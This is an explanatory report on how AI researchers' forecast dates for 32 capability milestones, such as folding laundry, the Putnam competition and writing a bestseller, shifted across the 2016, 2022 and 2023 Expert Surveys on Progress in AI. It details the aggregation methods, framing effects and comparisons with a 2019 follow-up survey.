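# How AI researchers' forecasts for specific tasks changed between the 2016, 2022 and 2023 expert surveys

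## The three surveys and the tasks they asked about

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) since 2016. This series of surveys asks researchers who publish at the main machine learning venues how fast AI will progress and how good or bad the results may be. Each survey also asks when AI will be able to do specific tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a bestselling novel, or matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates. The 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys share a list of 32 such tasks, or *milestones*.

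Because the milestones stayed the same, we can compare their forecast dates across the three surveys. The change in a milestone's date from one survey to the next is its *revision*. Nobody will know for years whether a forecast for 2040 is right, but a revision already shows how researchers responded to news. There was plenty of it, including OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, between the second and third surveys. Mostly different people answered each survey, so a revision is a shift in the field's average and doesn't necessarily mean that any particular researcher changed their mind.

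### Who answered

| Survey | When | Whom the team invited | Invitations | Responses | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2016 (questionnaire of 17 May) | All authors at the 2015 NIPS and ICML conferences | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2022 | 12 June to 3 August 2022 | A random half of the 2021 NeurIPS and ICML authors | about 4,271 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | 11 to 24 October 2023 | Authors of 2022 papers at six venues | 20,066 (18,459 working addresses) | 2,778 | 15% |

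Grace and John Salvatier of AI Impacts ran the first survey with Allan Dafoe, Baobao Zhang and Owain Evans, according to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The team wrote to everyone who had published in 2015 at NIPS (renamed NeurIPS in 2018) or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences. The response figures come from their paper, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The month of the survey is less certain, but the team probably settled the questionnaire in May, because AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* has the heading "16-05-17 AI Survey 12 – final".

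Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the second survey, which repeated the first with almost identical questions. They split the conference authors at random between their survey and another group's, then wrote to those in their half whose addresses they could find (AI Impacts, *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2022).

The third survey was far bigger. Grace and five co-authors added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal, JMLR, to the original two conferences. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes a pilot in which the team offered $50 to about a thousand people and nothing to another thousand. The response rate was much higher in the paid group, so the team extended the offer to everybody. The fullest account of the survey is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a journal paper by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (October 2025). They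 found that authors from the new venues held much the same opinions as authors from the old ones.

The 2023 survey's 15% response rate is above the roughly 10% expected for a survey sent to more than 20,000 people, according to an analysis of 199 surveys cited by Grace and colleagues. The median response rate in that analysis was 26%. Grace and colleagues also looked up 369 people who had responded in 2023 and 589 who had not. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee. So the sample leans somewhat academic and junior. This would distort revisions between surveys mainly if the lean changed from one survey to the next, because a constant lean would largely cancel out.

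Zhang and colleagues ran a follow-up survey in 2019, but they reworded many of the questions, and AI Impacts considers much of the data not directly comparable. There is also a fourth ESPAI, from 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* of 31 October 2025, Grace said its results would come soon, and they have since been published as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. AI Impacts describes it there as the largest survey of AI researchers "conducted at the time", although the 2023 edition had 2,778 respondents. AI Impacts lists no edition for 2025 or 2026.

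### What a milestone question looked like

The survey software gave each respondent four tasks chosen at random from the list. Each task got around 250 answers in 2023, but at most 44 on average in 2016, when 352 people were given four tasks each from a list of 32. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for a task to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years.

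In these surveys, a task is *feasible* once a lab with top-tier resources could get a machine to do it within a year of deciding to try. AI Impacts used this definition from the start, and told respondents to ignore whether any lab would decide to try. Each forecast date is therefore a guess about capability, and can fall well before any product or demonstration. This sensibly keeps business plans out of the answers, but it makes the forecasts harder to check afterwards. A successful demonstration shows that a task was feasible, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that it wasn't, particularly where no lab has much reason to try.

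The task descriptions run from a sentence to a short paragraph. For laundry, the machine must fold "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". A novel or short story has to be "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list", but it doesn't have to actually make the list. The level of skill required varies considerably between tasks. A translation system only has to match someone who speaks both languages but has no skill at translating, whereas the Putnam task requires a system to match the best human entrants.

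### The 32 tasks

The published list has no headings, and the grouping below is only a convenience. A few tasks could sit in more than one row.

| Kind | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Language (7) | Translate a newly discovered language using a single bilingual document; translate about as well as an untrained bilingual; handle telephone banking; answer simple factual questions using the web; answer open-ended factual questions using the web; answer factual questions that have no settled answer; write a high-school history essay |
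| Speech and vision (6) | Translate speech in a new language after learning from subtitled films; transcribe accented speech in a noisy place; read text aloud like a voice actor; group images of unfamiliar objects into classes; recognize an object after seeing one picture of it; re-create a filmed scene from a new angle |
| Games (8) | Beat the best Go players after no more training games than they have played; beat the best StarCraft II players half the time from video of the screen; play an unfamiliar computer game at novice level within ten minutes; beat the best players at new Angry Birds levels; beat professional testers at all Atari games; beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes of play; win the World Series of Poker; explain a machine's game moves to a layman |
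| Robotics (3) | Fold laundry; beat the fastest runners over 5 km of city streets with a two-legged robot; assemble any LEGO set from its instructions |
| Code (2) | Learn to sort lists much longer than any seen in training; write simple, readable Python from a specification and examples |
| Mathematics (2) | Match the best Putnam entrants; find and prove theorems fit for top journals |
| Creative work (3) | Compose a song that could reach the US Top 40; fake a new song by a particular artist; write a bestseller |
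| Science (1) | Work out the equations that govern a virtual world |

Several of these tasks have conditions that a short label can leave out, and those conditions can decide whether AI has done the task. In the clearest example, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, before the first survey, but this did not meet the Go milestone, which requires a system "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". According to a note to respondents, AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, while Lee had played 50,000 in his lifetime. The sorting task requires a system that learns to sort lists from examples, without being given the form of the solution, so an ordinary sorting program does not count.

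The team changed the task descriptions very little between surveys. AI Impacts mentions "several minor edits to task descriptions for ongoing accuracy", and a comparison of the 2016 and later texts shows edits of this kind. For example, the 2016 survey told respondents that some Atari games "have posed problems" for deep Q-networks, an early method for learning to play games, and the team later changed the wording to "initially posed problems".

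In 2023, the description of the task of recognizing an object from one picture still included the remark that deep networks "often need hundreds of examples", which cited a 2015 paper. A respondent who relied on this remark would have had a view of the field that was eight years out of date. People who publish at NeurIPS presumably knew that the field had advanced, but such remarks may have led some respondents to forecast later dates.

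The fixed list also included tasks that AI might already have done, because Grace and colleagues kept every task from 2016 "regardless of whether the authors would judge them to be already achieved". This was the right choice for measuring revisions. If they had dropped each task once AI could do it, they would have lost the cases in which researchers had most reason to change their dates. But it meant asking some respondents to predict when AI would do something they thought it had already done.

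For 2023 the team added seven tasks, which brought the total to 39:

- solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems
- installing the electrical wiring in a new house
- fine-tuning an open-source language model, that is, training it further so that it scores better on some benchmark
- finding and patching a security flaw in an open-source project with over 100,000 users
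- carrying out a machine learning study and writing it up to the standard of a leading conference
- replicating a published machine learning study
- building a website that handles payments

All seven new tasks require the machine to work from a brief without further human input, which few of the older tasks state explicitly. They have no forecasts from 2016 or 2022, so there are no earlier dates to compare with those from 2023.

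### Occupations and human-level AI

The surveys also included two much broader questions, each put to a different set of respondents. One concerned *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other concerned *full automation of labor* (FAOL), which arrives when, for every occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. Both definitions are about feasibility rather than adoption and exclude work where being human is itself an advantage, such as jury service.

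People in the FAOL group first gave dates for four occupations: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and gave a date for it, before answering the question about all occupations.

As defined, HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event. Yet in all three surveys the forecast date for FAOL was more than sixty years later than the date for HLMI, and Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. They suspect the wording had some effect, and they point out that only the HLMI group read an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Since two descriptions of nearly the same event can produce dates sixty years apart, a ten-year change in either date is hard to interpret. Forecasts for narrow tasks are better for studying how researchers respond to news, because two people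 predicting when AI will fold laundry are at least picturing the same thing.

### What AI did between the surveys

The second survey came six years after the first. In June 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, the neural network design used in later language models. In 2019 Pluribus, a program from Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook, beat professionals at six-player poker, and DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league in StarCraft II. OpenAI presented the language model GPT-3 in 2020. In 2021 the software company GitHub previewed Copilot, an assistant that wrote code using a descendant of GPT-3. All of this was public before the second survey closed on 3 August 2022.

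The next gap was only about fourteen months. OpenAI released ChatGPT near the start of it, on 30 November 2022, and GPT-4, a considerably stronger model, on 14 March 2023. When the third survey opened that October, researchers had had ChatGPT for ten months and GPT-4 for almost seven. Grace and colleagues note that the same period brought two widely signed public letters on AI safety and the first serious moves by governments toward regulation. Either the advances in AI or the change in how people talked about it could have shifted the respondents' forecasts.

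## Turning the answers into one date per task

Respondents gave three pairs of numbers per task, each pair consisting of a year and a probability. The survey team combined all the respondents' pairs into one *50% year*, the year by which the forecast gives the task an even chance of being feasible. Different ways of combining them produce dates that are several years apart, and occasionally more than a decade apart. Many changes in forecasts between surveys are smaller than that, so dates from different surveys are comparable only if they were calculated the same way.

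### From three answers to a curve

Grace and colleagues randomly assigned half the respondents to each form of the question. In what they call the *fixed-probabilities framing*, respondents were given chances (10%, 50% and 90%) and answered with numbers of years. In the *fixed-years framing*, they were given numbers of years (10, 20 and 50) and answered with chances. (The text of *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* has 25 years instead of 20, but the 2016 questions and answers published by AI Impacts have 20.) In AI Impacts' 2022 questionnaire, respondents typed their numbers into plain boxes and saw no curve.

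The team then fitted a curve to each person's three pairs. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Tom Adamczewski, 2024) gives two good reasons for doing this. First, we can't average "7 years" with "25% within 10 years" until both are points on a curve. Second, the fixed-years framing covers different calendar years in each survey (2026, 2036 and 2066 in the 2016 survey, but 2033, 2043 and 2073 in the 2023 survey). To compare those answers, we need to know what respondents would have said about the years in between.

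The curve comes from the gamma family, which has two parameters, a shape *k* and a scale *θ*. It gives the probability that a task is feasible within *t* years as

F(t) = 1 / (Γ(k) θᵏ) × ∫₀ᵗ xᵏ⁻¹ e^(−x/θ) dx

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the probability approach 100% as *t* grows. When *k* is 1, this is the exponential curve, which means that a task still out of reach has the same chance of becoming feasible in every year. When *k* is larger, the chance starts near zero and builds up. The scale *θ* stretches the whole curve over a longer or shorter time.

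For each respondent the team picked the *k* and *θ* that minimize the squared gaps between the stated probabilities and the curve:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

For the history essay in 2016, the median answers were 2 years for a 10% chance, 7 years for 50% and 15 years for 90%. A gamma curve with shape 2 and scale 4.2 gives 8%, 50% and 87% at those dates. The fit is close but not exact, because a curve with two parameters can't in general pass through three points.

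Some respondents' curves fit much worse than this. In one of Adamczewski's examples, the respondent gave a 90% chance by 150 years and the fitted curve gave 99.98%. He points out that the earlier papers never justified choosing the gamma family. But when he replaced it with more flexible curves that match all three answers exactly, the combined forecast for 2023 barely changed. In the bad fits he shows from the fixed-probabilities framing, the largest error is always at the 10% or 90% answer. So the gamma curve is probably harmless for the 50% year, at least for respondents who stated one.

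Grace and colleagues also discarded about 8% of the timing answers in 2023 and about 4% in 2022, mostly because they were incomplete or because the probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible. If someone typed "2033" where the form asked for a number of years, the researchers changed it to 10.

### From many curves to one date

To get the *aggregate forecast*, the team took the mean of all the respondents' probabilities for each future year. These means form a curve, and the 50% year is the point where it crosses 50%.

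Suppose three respondents have exponential curves that reach 50% at 2, 5 and 40 years ahead. After 5.7 years, their curves are at about 86%, 55% and 9%, which average 50%. The aggregate date is therefore 5.7 years ahead, slightly later than the median answer of 5. The table below shows what happens if the most skeptical respondent becomes even more skeptical.

| The three 50% points | Median answer | Mean answer | Averaged curve reaches 50% |
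|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 5 and 40 years | 5 | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| 2, 5 and 400 years | 5 | 135.7 | 6.5 |
| 2, 5 and never | 5 | none | 6.6 |

Averaging the probabilities limits the effect of an extreme answer, because no probability can fall below zero, but averaging the years has no such limit. In 2023 the team recorded "never" as 100,000,000 years, and in Adamczewski's tables the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70. Grace and colleagues found that their results did not depend on the value they used for "never", as we would expect from the last two rows of the table.

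The averaged curve is still quite sensitive to the number of very skeptical respondents. If some respondents think a task is centuries away and everyone else has an exponential curve with a 50% point of 5 years, the aggregate date is 5.8 years ahead when the skeptics are 10% of the sample, 7.1 years at 20%, and 10 years at a third. Going from 10% to 20% skeptics moves the date by more than a year, about the size of the average revision between 2022 and 2023, even if everyone else's forecasts stay the same.

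*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* calls its dates "medians". As AI Impacts explains in its notes on the paper, the word refers to the 50% point of the averaged curve, not the middle answer among the respondents.

### Other ways to combine the answers

The simplest alternative is to skip the curves. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* takes the median answer to the question about a 50% chance and adds it to the year of the survey. The result is easy to understand, and a few extreme answers can't move it much. But only people in the fixed-probabilities framing answered that question, so this method leaves out half of the sample. In 2016, only 24 people forecast the StarCraft task, so his date for it must come from roughly a dozen of them.

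People also tend to give round numbers. In the 2016 data, the median answer for a 50% chance was exactly 10 years for 15 of the 32 tasks. In Alexander's list for 2022, 22 of the 32 dates are exactly 5 or 10 years ahead. Raw medians are therefore a rather imprecise measure of revisions, because a median at a round number can stay there while many people change their answers, then jump by five years when a few more do.

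The next table compares the methods on some of the 2016 forecasts. The raw answers come from AI Impacts, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* gives the dates from the averaged curves.

| Task (2016 survey) | Median years to a 50% chance (fixed probabilities) | Median chance within 10 years (fixed years) | Years until the averaged curve reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 3 | 70% | 3.6 |
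| Fold laundry | 5.5 | 55% | 5.6 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 7 | 25% | 9.6 |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 10 | 65% | 7.8 |
| Beat the best Go players with limited training | 8.5 | 10% | 17.6 |
| Write a bestseller | 30 | 1% | 33 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 50 | 5% | 43.4 |

The choice of method hardly matters for laundry. For the essay, Alexander's date is 2023 and the averaged curve's is 2026, although both come from the same survey. The choice therefore affects how accurate the 2016 respondents appear. Alexander counts the essay task as achieved in 2023 and calls the forecast exactly right, but by the averaged curve it was about three years too late.

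Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, who ran the 2019 follow-up survey, used another method in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They fitted a gamma curve to each respondent's answers as before, but then took the median of all the shapes and, separately, the median of all the scales. The group forecast is the gamma curve with those two values. They cite evidence that this method produces more accurate forecasts and note that it is less sensitive to outliers. It also produces a steeper curve than averaging does, so the group looks more certain.

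In the example of 2, 5 and 40 years, this method gives 5 years, the same as the median answer, because all three curves have the same shape. When the shapes differ, it can give a date far from every respondent's forecast. Suppose three respondents' curves have shape 1 and scale 10, shape 4 and scale 1, and shape 9 and scale 5. These curves reach 50% after about 7, 4 and 43 years. The median shape is 4 and the median scale is 5, which come from different respondents, and a curve with those values reaches 50% after about 18 years. By comparison, the median answer is 7 years and the averaged curve gives about 8.

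For human-level AI (HLMI), the choice made little difference. The averaged curve for the 2016 answers gave 2061, and Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis gave 2058. The dates for writing a bestseller differ more. For the 2016 forecast, Alexander gives 2046, the averaged curve gives 2049, and Zhang and colleagues give 2059, presumably after refitting the answers in the same way. Anyone who took the 2016 date from one of these publications and a later survey's date from another could find a ten-year revision that never happened.

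Adamczewski would take the median of the respondents' probabilities in each year instead of the mean. He has "very low" confidence that this is an improvement, and chose it mainly because the median is the same whether taken over probabilities or over years. I see no decisive argument for any of these methods in general.

For measuring revisions, though, the averaged curve has a practical advantage: it uses both framings, and AI Impacts applied it in all three surveys.

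### Two forms of the same question

The two framings ask about the same curve, so they ought to lead to the same date. They don't. In 2023, HLMI was 34 years ahead for respondents in the fixed-years framing and 17 years ahead for those in the fixed-probabilities framing, according to Grace and colleagues. In 2016, people who had to name the date of a 50% chance of HLMI gave a median of 40 years, but people who had to name the chance of HLMI within 40 years gave a median of only 30%. Zhang and colleagues found in 2019 that the fixed-probabilities framing made forecasts 57% shorter. The effect also appears in the 2022 answers, as described in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*

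Nobody knows which framing gives the more accurate forecasts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* mentions earlier research that found similar differences but offered no clear guidance, so the team combined the two framings. An aggregate date can therefore be a compromise between two groups that disagree widely. For the Go task in 2016, one group's median forecast reached a 50% chance at 8.5 years. The other group's median was 25% at 20 years and 60% at 50 years, so it crossed 50% at around 40 years. The published figure of 17.6 years describes neither group well.

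This distorts revisions less than the dates themselves. Each survey split its respondents between the same two framings, so a framing effect that is constant across surveys shifts all the dates in the same direction and largely cancels when we subtract one date from another.

### Tasks less than ten years away

The framing effect is a bigger problem for tasks expected soon, because the earliest year in the fixed-years framing is 10 years ahead. Half of the sample therefore never directly stated a nearer date. Yet the aggregate date was within 10 years for 20 of the 32 tasks in 2016 and 33 of the 39 tasks in 2023.

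The raw answers from 2016 suggest that the framings disagree most consistently about these near tasks. For 13 tasks, the fixed-probabilities respondents' median answer for when the chance of success would reach 50% was less than 10 years. The fixed-years respondents were more pessimistic about all 13. For nine of them, including translation, phone banking and the history essay, their median chance of success within 10 years was 50% or lower. For the other four (StarCraft, Angry Birds, laundry and poker), their median was between 55% and 90%, but the fixed-probabilities respondents reached 90% in 10 years or less.

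For another 17 tasks, the median 50% answer was exactly 10, 20 or 50 years, which allows a direct comparison. The fixed-years respondents were more pessimistic about eight of these tasks, agreed exactly on six and were more optimistic about three. These are medians of small groups, so the counts are only a rough guide.

Even when a fixed-years respondent expects a task soon, the date depends heavily on the fitted curve. Suppose someone gives a task a 90% chance within 10 years. An exponential curve through that point reaches 50% after 3.0 years, while a gamma curve with shape 4 reaches it after 5.5 years. At 20 years, the next date on the form, the exponential curve is at 99% and the gamma curve at 99.9%, so a difference of two and a half years in the forecast depends on how the respondent rounds a number close to 100%. If they answer 100% for all three dates, any curve that rises steeply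 enough in the first ten years fits, and we can't tell from the answers whether they meant next year or eight years from now.

### The floor at zero

A gamma curve starts at 0% on the day of the survey and rises from there, so its 50% year cannot be in the past, even for a task that AI has already done. A respondent who thinks a task is already feasible can enter zero years, or 100% for every date, and according to Alexander a few did enter zero. Their curves jump to 100% almost immediately, but the aggregate date stays in the future unless about half of the sample agrees with them. For example, if 40% of respondents think that a task is already feasible and the rest have exponential curves with a 50% point of 5 years, the averaged curve reaches 50% after 1.3 years.

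Respondents can't give a date earlier than the survey itself, so a task's date can move later simply because the survey was run later. In 2016 the aggregate forecast for AI winning the World Series of Poker was 3.6 years ahead, or about the start of 2020. In the next survey, the earliest possible answer was the summer of 2022. The date would therefore have moved two and a half years later even if every respondent had known that AI could already do the task.

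Near dates also have less room to move earlier, because a forecast can't fall before the survey itself. If a task was 5 years ahead in July 2022, its 50% date was July 2027, and respondents in October 2023 could move that date earlier by 3.7 years at most. For a task that was 30 years ahead, they could move it by almost 29 years. A small revision to a near date may therefore be a large share of the most it could have moved.

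### Calendar years and years ahead

Respondents think in years from now, but measuring how their forecasts changed requires calendar dates. If the forecast for a task is 5 years in every survey, the predicted date moves from 2021 to 2027 to 2028, even though the number of years ahead stays the same. If respondents instead predict 2027 every time, the number they give falls from 11 to 5 to 4, which would look like rapid progress to someone comparing only the years ahead.

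In his comparison of the 2016 and 2022 surveys, Alexander calls the change in a task's forecast date its "advance". A positive advance, a little confusingly, means a *later* date. An advance of 0 means that the date stayed the same, and an advance of 6 means that the task stayed equally far away, because the surveys were six years apart. A forecast that stays the same number of years ahead in each survey has a *rolling horizon*.

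Forecasters can have a rolling horizon even if they learn from each passing year. When they find out that a task is still not feasible, they can rule out the earliest dates in their forecast, which alone should push the 50% year later by an amount that depends on the shape of the curve. With an exponential curve and a 50% point of 5 years, someone who learns only that the task is still not feasible should again say "5 years" after one year and after six. With shape 4 and the same starting point, the 50% date should move later by only about a week after one year, and after six years it should be 1.8 years away. So an unchanged "5 years" is reasonable for someone who thinks a breakthrough is equally likely in any year, but not for someone who expected steady progress toward a date.

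The exact timing of the surveys also matters. Respondents completed the first one between 3 May and 28 June 2016. The midpoint of the 2022 survey period came about six years and one month after the midpoint of that one, and the midpoint of the 2023 period came about fifteen months later. Grace and colleagues add the years ahead to the year of the survey, so 24 years in 2023 becomes 2047. This treats the second gap as exactly one year and understates any move to a later date by about three months. Zhang and colleagues were more careful, using a gap of 3.35 years between the 2016 survey and their own. Three months is trivial for a bestseller forecast that moves by a decade, but it is a quarter of a one-year revision.

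## From 2016 to 2022: most dates moved later

Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, the median forecast date moved later for 27 of the 32 tasks and earlier for five, according to Alexander's tabulation. The mean change was about one year later. Three tasks with much earlier dates pull that mean down: publishable theorems moved 29 years earlier, the Putnam competition 24 and a bestselling book 14. Without them, the mean change is 3.3 years later. The median change for all 32 tasks is three years later.

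The table below is in order of the 2016 date, and tasks with the same pair of dates share a row.

| Task | 2016 forecast | 2022 forecast | Change in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | 2027 | +8 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2020 | 2025 | +5 |
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | +4 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020.5 | 2025 | +4.5 |
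| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes; learn to sort long lists | 2021 | 2027 | +6 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2026.5 | +5.5 |
| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | 2027 | +5.5 |
| Handle telephone banking | 2022 | 2027 | +5 |
| Translate like an untrained bilingual | 2023 | 2027 | +4 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | +2 |
| Recognize an object after one picture | 2024 | 2027 | +3 |
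| Beat the best Go players with limited training | 2024.5 | 2032 | +7.5 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2025 | −1 |
| Re-create a scene from a new angle; transcribe speech in noise; read aloud like a voice actor; beat testers at all Atari games; assemble LEGO; answer open-ended factual questions; fake an artist's song; find the equations of a virtual world | 2026 | 2027 | +1 |
| Translate speech after learning from subtitled films | 2026 | 2028 | +2 |
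| Compose a Top 40 song | 2026 | 2029 | +3 |
| Explain a machine's game moves | 2026 | 2031 | +5 |
| Play an unfamiliar game like a novice; win a 5 km race on two legs; answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2032 | +6 |
| Translate a newly discovered language | 2036 | 2032 | −4 |
| Write a bestseller | 2046 | 2032 | −14 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | 2027 | −24 |
| Prove publishable theorems | 2066 | 2037 | −29 |

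Because the surveys were six years apart, a task's predicted date could move later even when researchers expected a shorter wait. They answered in years from the survey, and in 2022 they gave a shorter wait than in 2016 for 25 of the tasks, the same wait for five, and a longer wait only for poker (from 3 years to 5) and Go (from 8.5 to 10).

Some of the movement was also unavoidable, because the dates forecast in 2016 for eight of the tasks had already passed by 2022. This accounts for three of the eight years by which the poker forecast moved.

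### Why another count covers only 18 tasks

Grace and colleagues also compared the later surveys with 2016. They report that three forecasts moved earlier and 15 moved later "out of the 18 tasks asked in 2016". However, the 2016 survey covered 32 tasks, and they state in the same paper that the later surveys kept all of them. They do not explain where the 18 comes from.

The 2016 dates in the comparison probably came from a chart in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, which shows only the tasks that the team could describe accurately with a short label. An appendix to that paper marks exactly 18 tasks as included in the chart. Alexander's medians fit this guess, since three of the dates for those tasks moved earlier (theorems, Putnam and the bestseller) and 15 moved later.

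If so, leaving out the other 14 tasks did little harm, since by Alexander's medians 12 of them moved later and two earlier, almost the same proportion. The agreement is also mildly reassuring about the method, because Grace and colleagues used averaged curves that include both forms of the question, while Alexander's medians cover only the respondents who named a number of years.

### Near tasks slipped and distant ones came forward

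The median slip of three years describes very few of the tasks. Only two moved by exactly three years. Ten moved later by between five and six years, and nine moved by just one year in either direction. The size of the change depended heavily on how far away the task had seemed in 2016:

| Median forecast in 2016 | Tasks | Median change | Mean change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 10 years ahead | 13 | 5 years later | 5.1 years later |
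| Exactly 10 years ahead | 15 | 1 year later | 2.3 years later |
| 20 to 50 years ahead | 4 | 19 years earlier | 17.8 years earlier |

Rounding exaggerates the contrast. For all eight tasks in the "+1" row of the first table, the median answer went from 10 years to 5. If respondents had come to think such a task was about seven years off, some would have rounded to 5 and others to 10, so the measured delay could have been either one year or six.

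Chance probably contributes too. Each 2016 median comes from roughly one or two dozen answers, so a task that happened to get unusually short forecasts would tend to get longer ones in the next survey, and vice versa. But chance is a poor explanation for the theorems, Putnam and bestseller forecasts. These three tasks also had the latest 2016 dates in the averaged curves, which draw on roughly twice as many people, and one would expect them to be among the hardest on the list.

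### Occupations and human-level AI

The forecast dates for occupations also moved later, except the date for AI researchers, which moved earlier. In 2016 the aggregate forecast was that machines could replace truck drivers by 2027, retail salespeople by 2031 and surgeons by 2053, according to *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. Grace and colleagues found that all three dates were later in both 2022 and 2023 than in 2016.

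Of the four occupations, AI researcher had by far the most distant forecast. In 2016, respondents who had been undergraduates in Europe put it 80 years away, those who had studied in Asia 109 years and those in North America 124. Again, the furthest date moved earlier and the nearest ones moved later. Surgeon was the exception, because its date was 37 years away and still moved later, whereas all four tasks at about that distance moved earlier. Unlike surgery, those tasks involve only text and mathematics and require no manual work.

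Of the two forecasts for human-level AI, the date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) barely changed between 2016 and 2022, from 2061 to 2060, while the date for full automation of labor moved 26 years later, from 2138 to 2164. When forecasts are over a century away, a modest change in how many respondents are very skeptical can cause a shift that large, so it is weak evidence about anything that happened in AI.

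### The 2019 survey in between

Zhang and colleagues surveyed authors from the 2018 NeurIPS and ICML conferences, mostly in September and October 2019, and reused 18 of the 2016 tasks. This is a different set of 18 from the one in the chart. Each task got about 36 forecasts. They found that 13 of the 18 dates had moved *earlier* since 2016:

- The date for a bestseller went from 2059 to 2034.
- Putnam came forward by 29.3 years and publishable theorems by 11.9.
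- Beating professional testers at all Atari games went from late 2033 to 2024.
- Angry Birds was among the few that slipped, from 2020.6 to 2022.8.

This is hard to reconcile with the 2022 results. For the same 18 tasks, 14 of Alexander's medians are later than in 2016 and four are earlier. If both comparisons were right, researchers moved most of their dates earlier by 2019 and then moved them later over the next three years, when GPT-3 and Copilot were released. Differences in the questions and the calculations are a much more likely explanation for the conflict.

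The calculations matter a great deal for the 2016 baseline:

| Task | Median answer | Averaged curve | Zhang and colleagues' reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write a bestseller | 2046 | 2049 | 2059 |
| Beat testers at all Atari games | 2026 | about 2025 | late 2033 |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2019 | about 2020 | mid-2021 |

The bestseller dates differ partly because Alexander's 2046 date excludes the half of the sample who gave probabilities, and who were very doubtful about a bestseller. Including them through the averaged curve gives 2049. Zhang and colleagues also used both halves, so most of the remaining gap must come from how they combined the curves.

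Recalculating the 2016 forecasts was the right way to compare like with like, but the choice of method moves the Atari date by about eight years, almost as much as the reported revision of about nine. The 2019 forecast of 2024 would look almost unchanged next to the averaged curve's date of 2025.

The questions also differed. Respondents in 2019 forecast when a task would be "achieved and made public", rather than when it would be feasible. Since a lab can only achieve what is feasible, the new wording should produce later dates. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the wording could explain a later date in 2019, but that if the date is earlier, "we can be certain that researcher beliefs have changed".

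"Certain" is too strong, because the years in the fixed-years form of the question also changed, from 10, 20 and 50 years ahead in 2016 to 1, 5 and 10 in 2019. Naming nearer years may well encourage people to think of nearer dates. Half of the respondents also gave no answer for any year after 2029, so their 50% dates for distant tasks come entirely from extending a fitted curve.

Several task descriptions also changed. The high-school history essay became a ten-page essay for a college class, which is harder. The LEGO task became easier, because the 2016 text required the robot to use "non-specialized robotics hardware" and the 2019 text allows specialized hardware. Zhang and colleagues mention LEGO as a task on which researchers had become more optimistic, but the change in wording may explain this.

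These objections weaken the bestseller result least. The 2016 task was to write a novel or short story good enough to make the *New York Times* bestseller list. The 2019 task was harder, because the AI had to write a novel that actually made the list. The forecast date still moved 25 years earlier, to 2034, close to the 2032 forecast in the 2022 survey. So researchers had probably made most of this revision by late 2019, before GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the researchers were responding to early transformer-based language models.

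The same may be true of Putnam, where the 2019 change is as large as the one Alexander found for 2022. For publishable theorems, the 2019 change was less than half the size of the 2022 one, so more of that revision may have come after 2019. The statistical evidence for individual tasks is weak, though. Only three (Putnam, Atari and grouping images) changed significantly, and only on one of the two tests the team ran.

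### The rolling horizon

Alexander compares the slippage with an old joke that fusion power always stays 30 years away. Charles Platt noticed that forecasts also tend to put transformative AI about 30 years away whenever people make them, a pattern known as Platt's law. If a forecaster had followed this rule exactly, their dates would have slipped by six years between 2016 and 2022. The median slip was three years, so Alexander puts the respondents about halfway between following Platt's law and keeping their original dates.

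His explanation is that respondents use a number of years to convey an attitude. Saying that a task is six years away suggests, in any year, that it is hard but possible and that the people working on it deserve support. On this account, the 2016 respondents called the easy-sounding tasks about three years away, the medium ones five to ten and the hard ones about 50, and the 2022 respondents did much the same. The 2016 group looked prescient, in his view, because AI happened to achieve several medium-sounding tasks at about the predicted time.

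This is plausible, particularly for respondents who had only a few minutes to answer a question they had never considered, but it only partly fits the table. The hard-sounding tasks did not stay 50 years away. Theorems went from 50 years to 15, and Putnam from 35 years to 5. Eight medium-sounding tasks went from 10 years to 5. Even the history essay, which Alexander uses to show how the forecasts got worse, went from 7 years to 3. If it had stayed 7 years away, its date would have been 2029 instead of 2025. The pattern he describes appears mainly in tasks that were already less than ten years away. HLMI doesn't follow Platt's law either, since it went from 45 years away to 38.

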